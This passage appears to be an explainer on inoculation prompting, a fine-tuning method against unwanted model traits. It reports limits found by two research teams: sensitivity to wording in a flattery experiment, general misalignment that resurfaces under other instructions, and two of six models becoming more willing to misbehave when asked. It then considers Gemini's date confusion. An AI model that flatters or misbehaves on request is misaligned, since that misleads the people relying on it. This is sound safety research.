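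The wording of the instruction matters a lot. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The researchers suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour before training. This was a useful guide in most of their experiments, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90, but it failed for a base model that didn't follow instructions.

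The model also still learns the behaviour to some extent. Tan and colleagues could bring the general misalignment back fairly easily with other instructions, including one that only mentioned writing code. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more willing to misbehave when asked. They also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Neither team tested reinforcement learning.

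Inoculation only works against a trait that the developer already knows about and can put into words. Gemini's date confusion would be a good candidate, since an instruction such as "Assume that it is still 2025" describes it fairly well. Google DeepMind didn't try this, so we don't know whether inoculation would succeed where deleting the 734 date prompts failed.
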